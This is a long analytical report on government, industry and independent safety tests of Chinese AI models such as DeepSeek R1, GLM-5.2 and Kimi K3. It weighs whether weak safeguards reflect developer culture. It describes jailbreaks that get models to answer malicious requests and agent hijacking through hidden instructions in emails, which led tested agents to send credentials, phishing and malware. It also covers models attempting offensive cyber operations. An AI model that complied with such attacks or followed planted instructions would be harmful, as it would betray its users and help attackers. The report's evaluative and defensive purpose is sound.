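# Safety evaluations of Chinese frontier AI models and what they show about developer culture

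## Chinese models, safety tests and the question of developer culture

Safety evaluations of AI models test how a model behaves when someone tries to misuse it or turn it against its user. In January 2025 the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that brought Chinese AI close to the leading American systems. Since then government bodies, security firms, academics and Chinese evaluators have run such tests on the most capable Chinese models. They have mostly found weaker protection against misuse than in the leading American models, and answers that follow the positions of the Chinese state. These findings may reflect companies that do not care much about safety, but the tests measure only the models, so a reader needs to know something about the firms, the tests and the idea of a safety culture before drawing that conclusion.

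### The developers and their open releases

The tests repeatedly cover models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. These are quite different kinds of firm, as the Stanford policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) showed. Alibaba is a large publicly traded company and China's leading cloud provider, and its cloud arm makes the Qwen models. DeepSeek is an offshoot of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which financed it. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University, makes the GLM models and has state entities among its investors. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, is a Beijing start-up that Yang Zhilin founded in 2023 after doing AI research at Carnegie Mellon University. Its backers include Alibaba and Tencent.

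The start-ups' valuations have risen very quickly. In December 2025 Meinhardt and colleagues put Moonshot's value at about $4 billion and Z.ai's at $5.6 billion. By September 2026 the companies were valued at $50 billion and $66 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in a controlling share himself, as Dina (2026) reported in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reported that a second round valued the company at about $92 billion. State capital supplied 27% of that round, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*.

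Besides these four, Chinese developers include ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, large internet companies for which AI is one business among several, and younger start-ups such as MiniMax and StepFun. The label "Chinese developers" therefore covers different kinds of organization, and a cloud conglomerate and a hedge fund's research offshoot may not share a culture.

Most Chinese frontier developers release open-weight models. They publish each model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful text, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on private servers.

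Chinese laboratories give their weights away largely for commercial reasons. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. American export controls have restricted Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips since 2022. Once the weights are public, other companies can serve the model on their own machines, while Moonshot still sells its own access and subscriptions. Alibaba hopes that people who build on Qwen will buy its cloud services. Open release also earns researchers the respect of their peers and puts pressure on rivals. For example, Baidu's chief executive had long praised closed models, but the company released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025.

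The Chinese state supports openness in AI up to a point. Xi Jinping called for it in a July 2026 speech, but in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that Xi also demanded security and controllability in that speech, and argues that Beijing has not decided how to balance these demands with openness. Meanwhile, *China Focus* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, cites data from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in which Chinese models account for 41% of a year's downloads.

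Open release does not seem to be evidence of carelessness in itself, even though it gives the model to anyone, including criminals. The commercial motives would be enough to lead even a firm that worried a great deal about misuse to release its models openly. OpenAI and Google also publish open-weight models, though not their strongest. The habit can also change. In November 2026 Alibaba withheld the weights of its new flagship, as Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.

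### What the tests measure

A refusal is a chatbot declining a request, such as a request to write an email that will trick bank customers into giving up their passwords. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make the chatbot answer anyway, and it works if the chatbot writes the email.

In agent hijacking, the victim is the agent's own user. An AI agent is a model that acts for its user through other software, for instance by reading mail or running programs. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the morning's messages, one of which contains hidden instructions to send the user's login details to a stranger. A hijacked agent follows those instructions without the user knowing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, staged such attacks in a simulated environment. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings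 and Risks*, an announcement by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on login credentials.

Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. The rate depends on the attack as well as the model, and it can vary widely between attacks on the same model.

A test result also depends on which safeguards were present. A model-level safeguard is a tendency to refuse that the developer has trained into the model. A system-level safeguard is a filter, classifier or monitor that the operator of a service runs around the model. In the bank example, the model might write the fraudulent email and a separate classifier might block it before the user sees it. Someone who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals but not the classifier. They can also retrain the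 model, and Meinhardt and colleagues note that various investigators found Chinese models' censorship guardrails fairly easy to remove. So a test on downloaded weights measures only the model, while a test through the developer's own app also measures any safeguards the developer has put around the model.

### Safety culture and how outsiders look for it

An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the phrase "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals which ensure that safety issues receive, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". The group considered sound procedures insufficient if staff followed them mechanically. It also wanted staff to question what they were doing and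 feel answerable for it.

Other industries borrowed the term and used it more loosely. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide for the railways, lists several competing definitions, including "The way we do things around here", and says that no universal one exists. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes culture as making safety measures legitimate rather than carrying them out. For example, culture can give a junior pilot permission to overrule a senior one.

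For an AI developer, safety culture can mean the shared priorities and habits that determine how the organisation treats safety when nothing outside compels it to act. This is narrower than the nuclear definition. The IAEA's group treated national legislation as the top layer of its framework and adequate funding as a requirement. Here, culture covers how a firm uses the freedom and means it has, but not the law or funding themselves. They have to be kept separate to judge how far an observed result is due to culture and how far to other causes. If poverty and legal pressure were part of culture, every weak safeguard would prove a weak culture by definition.

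The distinction is awkward to apply to Qwen4-Max. Alibaba said at the launch that it had removed training data aimed at boosting attack skills and had added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Stan observes that these changes followed outside scrutiny of earlier Qwen models. The changes may make the model safer whatever the motive, but they would be stronger evidence about Alibaba's habits if they had come without that scrutiny.

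The IAEA's group accepted that attitudes are intangible, but reasoned that they leave tangible traces that an assessor can use to test for the underlying attitudes. The agency gathers this evidence at nuclear plants through on-site visits to review documents and procedures, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes. A foreign evaluator of a Chinese AI company usually has no such access, and cannot interview the engineers or sit in on the meeting that approved a launch.

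The remaining evidence is what the company publishes and what it releases. Published documents are easy to grade, but they are also easy to write. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 75% for a "strong risk culture", based on passages about embedding risk-aware practices in daily work. The IAEA's group had foreseen this problem and expected everyone in the industry to insist that they already did what it described. It is harder to exaggerate how safe a released model is, because outsiders can test whether it refuses a request, and they don't need the developer's permission when the weights are open.

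The organisational theorist Edgar Schein, quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, advised investigators to look for places where an organisation's visible behaviour conflicts with its stated values, and then to find out what drives the behaviour. Such a conflict exists when a company promises to prevent its model from complying with dangerous requests and the model complies anyway. The cause is much harder to find, because a refusal rate does not show whether a worried engineer could have delayed the launch or whether anyone tried.

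### From weak safeguards to little concern

Meinhardt and colleagues see "some evidence" that Chinese developers may be less focused on AI safety than their American counterparts, citing CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models were 12 times more susceptible to jailbreaking. NIST's announcement gives that figure for agent hijacking instead. For jailbreaking, NIST reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models, which is coincidentally almost the same ratio.

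The mix-up doesn't change the size of the gap, but it affects what we can infer about developer culture. Protection against hijacking serves the paying customer, so even a firm with no interest in the wider public has a reason to want it. Poor protection may therefore point to weak engineering. Resistance to jailbreaks mainly protects third parties, such as the bank customers in the example, so weakness there is closer to what people mean when they say a company does not care.

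Even then, inferring little concern for safety from weak safeguards depends on four assumptions, any of which could be false. The weakness must be real and not a product of the test. The developer must have had the means to do better and must have regarded the requests as dangerous. Finally, outside rules must not have directed its effort elsewhere.

Differences in safety results may simply reflect test conditions. An evaluator who compares the bare weights of a Chinese model with an American service that has its filters running will measure the effect of the filters as well as differences in training. The choice of attack, language and model version can also change the result.

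Regulation could explain where the effort went. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that between 2020 and 2022 Beijing made content control the top priority of its AI governance, and built its rules around information flows rather than the safety and ethical concerns then current in the West. Developers must complete a filing with the internet regulator before opening certain services to the public, which gives them good reason to assign their safety staff to political content. Webster also notes that "safety" and "security" are generally the same word in Mandarin, so a company that promises one may mean the other.

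Limited resources may also be partly to blame, since safety training and testing use chips and skilled people that a developer also needs to make its next model competitive. Meinhardt and colleagues describe DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai as working under tighter limits than Alibaba and concentrating on a single flagship model each. This excuse was stronger in 2025 than it is now that two of those firms have grown roughly twelvefold in value in a year, although they still cannot buy the chips that export controls block.

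Finally, developers may disagree with their testers about what counts as harm. People at a nuclear plant agree on what accident they must prevent, but people working on AI have no such consensus, so a tester who marks an answer as a failure is applying a particular list of dangers. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that until recently work in China paid little attention to risks such as the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that evaluations by the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab have since moved closer to British and American practice. Unfamiliarity with these risks only partly excuses developers, because safety culture, as the nuclear industry uses the term, includes asking what could go wrong.

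These explanations lead to different expectations about the rest of the evidence.

| Main cause of the weak safeguards | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Little concern for safety | A developer that has the means, and that acknowledges a danger, still releases models with weak protection against it until outsiders apply pressure. |
| Test conditions | The gap shrinks sharply when testers compare open weights with open weights, or service with service, under the same attacks. |
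| Regulation | Safeguards are strong on subjects that Chinese rules cover, weak on those they leave alone, and change when the rules change. |
| Resources | Richer developers protect their models better than poorer ones, and each developer improves as its money, chips and staff grow. |
| Ideas of harm | Models refuse reliably where Chinese developers and evaluators see danger, and fail mainly on requests that only foreign testers count as dangerous. |

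More than one cause can affect the same model, and some causes would have similar effects. Regulation and a developer's views of harm, for example, would both make a model strict on some subjects and lax on others. The most informative cases are dangers that a developer acknowledges but the law does not require it to address, because neither regulation nor a different view of harm can explain a weak safeguard there.

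The report therefore begins with what the government evaluators measured and under what conditions, then considers whether independent, Chinese and developer tests agree with them. Next, it separates political filtering, the habit of refusing or slanting answers on subjects sensitive to the Chinese state, from protection against misuse. This distinction is needed to examine what Chinese rules require and what they leave to the developer. The report then considers how much resources and ideas of harm explain. After that, it covers developers' disclosures, promises and conduct, and compares developers with one another, since these bear most directly on how much remains for culture to explain.

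## Reading the government evaluations and their test conditions

Most government testing of Chinese models comes from CAISI, which used to be the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to reorganise the institute under its new name and purpose (NIST, 2025). President Trump's AI Action Plan then directed CAISI to publish evaluations of the most advanced Chinese models. CAISI also makes voluntary testing agreements with AI developers. Its duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST's web page for the body under its current name.

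An agency with these duties is not a disinterested judge of Chinese technology. Its results can still be good evidence, but readers need to know how it got them. CAISI's 2026 publications describe the test conditions in enough detail for readers to tell which comparisons between Chinese and American models are fair.

### DeepSeek in September 2025

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Of the 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, 13 measured performance rather than safety. The two headline safety results both concern R1-0528, which NIST calls DeepSeek's most secure model. Under a common jailbreak, it complied with 94% of harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models, and it was twelve times as likely as they were to be hijacked.

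Press accounts of the full evaluation give some of the figures behind these averages. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's models gave detailed answers to harmful requests in 95% to 100% of tests with public jailbreaks, while the American models complied in 5% to 12%. NIST's 94% falls just below the DeepSeek range, so Ticong may be describing different requests or a different scoring method. Ticong also reports that R1 tried to send a user's two-factor login codes to an attacker in 37% of hijacking tests, compared with 4% for the American models. *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* (Daily Security Review) reports that in another test, V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of attempts and the leading American model sent none.

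The jailbreak result reflects badly on DeepSeek because the test was easy to pass. The model answered 94 out of 100 openly malicious requests under a common attack that any developer could have looked up and trained against. A careful developer's model might fail against a new attack, but failing against a well-known one is harder to excuse. Either DeepSeek did little training against such attacks or the training did not work.

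The hijacking ratio is less reliable, because the success rate depends so much on the attacker. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, had shown this with an American model, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI staff then worked with red-teamers from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, to develop new attacks for that model, and the best of these worked 81% of the time. A low rate may therefore mean only that nobody has tried very hard to break the model.

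Attack success also depends on the number of attempts. When CAISI's staff repeated five hijacking tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Repetition could also narrow the gap in Ticong's figures. If attempts were independent, an attack that works 4% of the time would succeed at least once in 25 tries about 64% of the time, and one that works 37% of the time would be almost certain to succeed. The gap would shrink from ninefold to a factor of about 1.6. Real attempts are not independent, as the modest rise from 57% to 80% suggests, so the gap would probably shrink by less. Still, "12 times likelier" describes one set of attacks under one set of rules and should not be read as a fixed property of the models.

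CAISI did call the results preliminary, and it added that including a model did not amount to endorsing it, as MeriTalk reported.

### The evaluations of 2026

CAISI's next DeepSeek evaluation, a note on DeepSeek V4 Pro published in May (CAISI, 2026), covers only capability and cost. The lack of safeguard results doesn't mean that V4 Pro passed a safety test. In July, CAISI compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with DeepSeek V4, and V4 did worse.

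CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most useful of these documents for judging safeguards, because it separates several kinds of misuse and explains how CAISI tested each. The results are mixed.

To test for hijacking, CAISI placed 31 publicly available attacks in the emails, calendar events and documents that an agent would read during its work. It selected the attack that worked best on each model in a trial round, then tested that attack on new cases. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also ran an automated system that searches for new attacks tailored to a particular model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. The automated test covered only one malicious task and one delivery method, with five runs, so CAISI was right to describe GLM-5.2 only as "potentially more robust" than other Chinese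 open-weight models.

The test of malicious cyber requests consisted of 30 questions, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI asked them plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the questions either way. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so an attacker who used one might have got less help than without it.

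This result looks very different from DeepSeek's 94%. The two results cannot establish a trend, since they come from different companies' models and CAISI may have used different requests and jailbreaks. But GLM-5.2 shows that a Chinese developer can publish weights that mostly refuse openly malicious cyber requests, even under public jailbreaks and with no external filter. This is evidence against the view that weak safeguards are unavoidable for Chinese companies or for open-weight models.

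GLM-5.2 did much worse when the malicious purpose was not spelled out. CAISI gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model works as an agent for up to 300 turns, trying to write a program that exploits a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.2 never refused. Ten tasks is a small sample. If they were drawn at random from all such tasks, a model that refused a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none of them. The result therefore rules out that GLM-5.2 usually refuses this work, but perhaps not that it occasionally does.

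Whether a model should refuse such tasks is also debatable. Security researchers build exploits to find out how serious a flaw is, and the tasks included no stated intent to cause harm. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent help with cyberattacks when a request is not framed as overtly malicious. That fits a model that responds to a request's wording and takes little account of how the work could be used.

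GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones, and in more detail. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. The test therefore measures willingness to help, not how useful the help would be to someone trying to make a weapon.

Six days after the GLM-5.2 assessment came out, UK AISI and CAISI published their report on Moonshot's model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. One test was a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step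 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real one would be harder to attack. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own once someone gave it network access and told it to.

That capability makes the missing refusals more serious. A model that can't carry out an attack does little harm by agreeing to try, so its developer could reasonably put effort into something other than refusals. That excuse gets weaker as models improve, and they have improved quickly. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that CAISI assessed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, in September 2026 and found that it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's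 AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as the previous model at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

### Filters on one side of the comparison

When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, it accessed the American models through cloud services with their system-level safeguards on, including classifiers for particular dangerous subjects where the developer had set them up. It ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers and added no system-level safeguards. GLM-5.2 answered more biology questions than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, but that result compares a model with one layer of protection to models with at least two.

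Suppose, for example, that two developers have trained their models equally well, and each model answers 40 out of 100 malicious requests. The first developer also runs a filter that blocks 32 of those 40 answers before the user sees them. A tester who compares the first developer's service with the second developer's bare weights will report compliance rates of 8% and 40%. The second model will look five times worse, even though its training was just as good.

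The real filters may be better or worse than that, and CAISI did not publish the biology results with the American filters off. It did publish such results for exploit development. CAISI ran ExploitBench a second time to measure capability, using versions of the American models with system-level safeguards disabled to reduce refusals. The refusals trained into the models stayed active. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, captured 57% of the available milestones in building exploits, GPT-5.5 captured 41% and Opus 4.8 captured 38%, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2.

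The American models therefore did more of this work than GLM-5.2 despite their trained refusals. The scores do not show whether the American models refused occasionally, but they clearly did not refuse as a rule. It seems to be mainly the filters that keep the public from getting exploits out of these models. Since American models without their filters will also do the work, GLM-5.2's record of never refusing is less damning of Z.ai's training than it first appears.

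The Kimi K3 assessment used yet another configuration. The evaluators compared capabilities and ran the closed American models with system-level safeguards disabled. The high scores for American models therefore give no evidence about whether those safeguards work, and the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards failed to prevent offensive work applies only to Kimi K3. The evaluators published that finding four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, and they mention "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" without describing them, so it is unclear whether Moonshot was running any filters of its own during the test.

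| Evaluation | American models | Chinese models | What it found about safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Configuration not given in NIST's announcement | Configuration not given in NIST's announcement | R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak, against 8%; hijacking was 12 times likelier |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Capability and cost tests only | Weights on CAISI's servers | Nothing published |
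| GLM-5.2, safeguard and hijacking tests, July 2026 | System-level safeguards on | Weights on CAISI's servers, no system-level safeguards | Mostly refused malicious cyber requests; never refused exploit tasks; answered more biology questions than American models |
| GLM-5.2, capability tests, July 2026 | System-level safeguards off | Weights on CAISI's servers, no system-level safeguards | Not a test of safeguards, but American models also built exploits |
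| Kimi K3, July 2026 | System-level safeguards off | Hosting not described | Safeguards did not prevent offensive cyber work |

CAISI had a good reason for the uneven set-up in the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests. It wanted to test each model as people would use it, and people who run GLM-5.2 at home get no filter, while Claude subscribers cannot turn the filter off. This is the right comparison for a government worried about criminals, who can choose between the two products and will presumably pick the one that helps them. It is also the right comparison for a company that wants to host a Chinese model itself and needs to know what protection it would have to add.

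Testing downloaded weights is a poor way to find out how hard Z.ai tried to make GLM-5.3 safe. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own service or DeepSeek's, and it warned that such tests might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai says it trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Tests on downloaded weights rightly leave out filters that a criminal would never meet, but we could learn something about the company from those filters. Fasano and colleagues' tests of GLM-5.3 for Anthropic have a similar problem, because they compared it with Claude models that had safeguards on.

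Z.ai arguably had a greater duty to build protection into the training because it chose to publish the weights, knowing that they would not include its filters. A weak result on the bare weights may therefore reflect worse on Z.ai than it would on the developer of a closed model. But publishing the weights also reduces the incentive to train in refusals. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound, since people who hold the weights can remove the refusals altogether. A developer who knows this may conclude that training in more refusals would annoy honest users and barely slow down skilled criminals. That conclusion would be questionable, because trained refusals still stop people who lack the skill or patience to remove them, but a developer could reach it without being indifferent to harm.

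CAISI ran the Chinese models GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 (an earlier Moonshot model) in the same way, without system-level safeguards. GLM-5.2 answered the fewest sensitive biology questions, and since filters can't explain that difference, it must come from the models themselves.

### What an open-weight American model adds

Including an American model that anyone can download would fix the uneven comparison. Testers can run such a model and a Chinese one under the same conditions, on their own servers and with no filter. If the American model refuses and the Chinese model complies, the difference must come from the models. OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of CAISI's four American comparators in September 2025, was a suitable candidate.

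NIST's announcement does not give a separate safety result for gpt-oss or name the American models behind the 8%. If the 8% is a simple average over all four American models, their rates add up to 32%, so gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the malicious requests, even if the other three answered none. If the average covers fewer models, the maximum is lower. If Ticong's range of 5% to 12% includes gpt-oss, the maximum is 12%. Under any of these assumptions, most of the gap between R1-0528 and the American models remains when R1-0528 is compared only with gpt-oss, which also has open weights.

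If CAISI left gpt-oss out of the jailbreak average, the 8% covers only closed models, and filters could explain much of the gap. To explain all of it, they would have to block about 91% of the answers the models would otherwise have given, which is high but conceivable for a well-known attack and openly malicious requests. Ticong's claim that CAISI ran all the models from local weights, which would rule out filters, is unlikely to be right for GPT-5 and Opus 4, because their weights are private. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI also says that it queried OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services.

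The DeepSeek gap is probably real, but the numbers alone make it look more certain than it is. Publishing the jailbreak rate for gpt-oss would settle most of the doubt.

Even a clean comparison with gpt-oss would not establish the cause of the difference. It would show that a developer can train fairly robust refusals into open weights, and therefore that open models need not be this weak. But OpenAI had more money and more experience of safety training than DeepSeek, so the comparison would not separate the effect of culture from that of resources. It would also cover only one American company. CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 don't add another American open-weight model to compare, because the American models they used, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, were all closed.

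### The dispute over CAISI's impartiality

Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as a national victory. In NIST's announcement he called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", said that American AI dominates, and described reliance on foreign AI as "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation covered three models from one foreign company, so it could not support such a broad conclusion. Politicians soon used the evaluation too, and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) includes a call from Representative LaHood to ban DeepSeek on government devices.

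The angriest response came from Eric Hartford, who called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford makes AI models that he describes as uncensored, such as Dolphin, so he too has a stake in how people think about refusals. He argues that CAISI found no backdoors or spyware in DeepSeek's weights, and that it blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running the weights on one's own computer, which does not. He attributes the jailbreak result to DeepSeek having spent less on safety training. He also complains that CAISI used private benchmarks that nobody else can check and left out other open models and earlier American ones.

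Some of Hartford's criticism is mistaken. NIST did not list a backdoor among its findings, and a model can be easy to jailbreak or hijack without containing one. Running the weights locally keeps a user's data away from DeepSeek's servers, but it does not protect an agent that reads a malicious email. Hartford is also wrong that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, because the comparison included gpt-oss. Elsewhere in the essay, he calls the larger version of gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak". He gives no figures, and a skilled person who picks the attack will get different results from a tester who applies a common one. If he is right, though, gpt-oss may be a weaker comparator than the 8% suggests.

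His complaint about private benchmarks is stronger, but there is a good reason to keep some tests private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which inflates their models' scores. DeepSeek V4 did better on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report than on CAISI's, some of which were not public. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made V4 look bad. Publishing sensitive biology questions might also be risky. But when tests are private, outsiders cannot see whether the requests were reasonable or the scoring fair. This matters more for safeguards than for mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong.

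The best evidence against the charge of bias is that CAISI has repeatedly published results that do not suit Lutnick's story. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 was more cost-efficient than the most cost-competitive American model on five out of seven benchmarks. It also praised GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, and it took steps to test that model fairly when it could easily have made it look worse. CAISI used the settings that Z.ai recommended, reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that its copy was working properly, and ran the mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai, without which scores were 5% to 10% lower.

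British evaluators provide another check. UK AISI put its name to the Kimi K3 assessment, including the finding on safeguards. It also tested GLM-5.2 on 70 cyber tasks and found it comparable to models that included Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and CAISI made the same comparison. Britain is an American ally and hardly neutral about China, but it has much less commercial interest than the United States does in whether American models beat Chinese ones. However, this agreement is mostly about capabilities, and the only British evidence on refusals and jailbreaks is the Kimi K3 finding.

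The Claude experiment, with its jump from 11% to 81%, is weaker evidence of CAISI's even-handedness than it looks. CAISI's staff did publish an embarrassing number about an American model, but they released it on 17 January 2025, when they still worked for the AI Safety Institute and before President Trump took office. The experiment is therefore some evidence of the staff's habits, but not much evidence of the instructions they have had since.

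Politics has probably affected which models CAISI writes about more than the scores it reports. The model assessments in NIST's list of CAISI publications since the reorganisation are all of Chinese models (DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi), as the Action Plan requires. American models appear in them as the standard of comparison, and the ones CAISI names all come from OpenAI or Anthropic. Hartford reasonably asked where Meta's Llama was. If Llama or another American company's model had done as badly as DeepSeek's, the data would have suggested a difference between developers more than one between countries. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), which used Cisco's testing platform, tested only open-weight models, but it included ones from Meta, Google and Microsoft alongside Chinese ones.

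Hartford's request for older American models is more relevant to developer culture than to buyers, who have to choose among the products available today. DeepSeek was a young company in 2025, and OpenAI's early models might also have done badly on CAISI's tests. But OpenAI had to work out much of its safety training itself, whereas DeepSeek could read about several years of other people's work before it released R1. A fair comparison with an earlier American laboratory would have to allow for both that advantage and DeepSeek's smaller budget.

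## Checking them against independent, Chinese and developer tests

CAISI chose the requests, attacks and hosting for its evaluations, so a mistake in any of them could affect all its results. A second tester can catch such a mistake only by doing something differently. If a group in Beijing reran CAISI's test with the same requests and attacks and got the same results, that would address the suspicion of American bias, but any flaw in the requests would remain. Using new requests guards against the possibility that CAISI's were unrepresentative. Testing through a different access route, such as the developer's own service, shows whether the developer's filters add much to the model's trained refusals.

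Security firms, non-profits and Chinese institutes have varied all of these, often at the same time. A finding is probably sound if such different tests agree on it, but when they disagree, it can be hard to tell which difference was responsible.

### Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1

At the end of January 2025, days after R1 came out, the American networking company Cisco published a test of it. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful behaviours that range from cybercrime to misinformation. An automated program then searched for a jailbreak for each request and found one for all 50, an attack success rate of 100%. The test cost less than $50.

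*Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) compares this rate with 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview, the best performer, and gives no figure for any other model. But Cisco tested six models, and the comparison looks different when the other four, whose rates fell in between, are included.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
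| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | Open | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | Open | 96% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Closed | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | Closed | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | Closed | 36% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | Closed | 26% |

Some of these figures are better supported than others. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* names the six models and says that the four between R1 and o1 ranged from 36% to 96%. That range matches the 96% for Llama in TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* and the 36% for Claude in Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. TechRadar attributes the 86% to "GPT 1.5 Pro", which doesn't exist, but by elimination it must mean GPT-4o. The 64% for Gemini is the least certain because it comes from HackSignal's *DeepSeek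 AI Model Shows Critical Security Flaws in Cisco Testing*, which contradicts the other reports by giving Claude 26%.

Llama's result matters most for judging whether the weakness was specific to Chinese models. Meta is a very rich American company, and it published Llama's weights, as DeepSeek did with R1's. Llama's 96% means the program found jailbreaks for 48 of the 50 requests, two fewer than for R1. That difference could easily be chance, because a model with a true rate of 96% would fail on all 50 requests about 13% of the time. Cisco's test is therefore good evidence that R1 was very weak, but not that it was weaker than the leading American open-weight model of the time.

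Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", but its own results give little support for this. Of the two reasoning models tested, R1 did worst and o1-preview did best, while Llama, which was not a reasoning model, did almost as badly as R1. Cisco also has a commercial interest in alarming results, since it sells a product that protects AI systems and its post advised companies to buy third-party protection. But it would benefit equally from finding that American models were weak.

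Cisco's test does support CAISI's finding that a common jailbreak worked on R1-0528 94% of the time. The two testers used different attacks on different versions of R1, and both found almost no resistance. Their results for American models differ. The American models in CAISI's comparison complied 8% of the time, but they were newer than the ones Cisco tested and did not include Llama.

### FAR.AI's tests and the role of filters

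CAISI's later tests of Chinese models used downloaded weights, so they don't show whether the developers' own services are safer. Researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit founded in Berkeley, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in May through DeepSeek's official API, which lets customers' software use the model on DeepSeek's servers (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). V4 Pro refused every harmful request they made directly, but under attack it complied with 98% to 100% of requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism.

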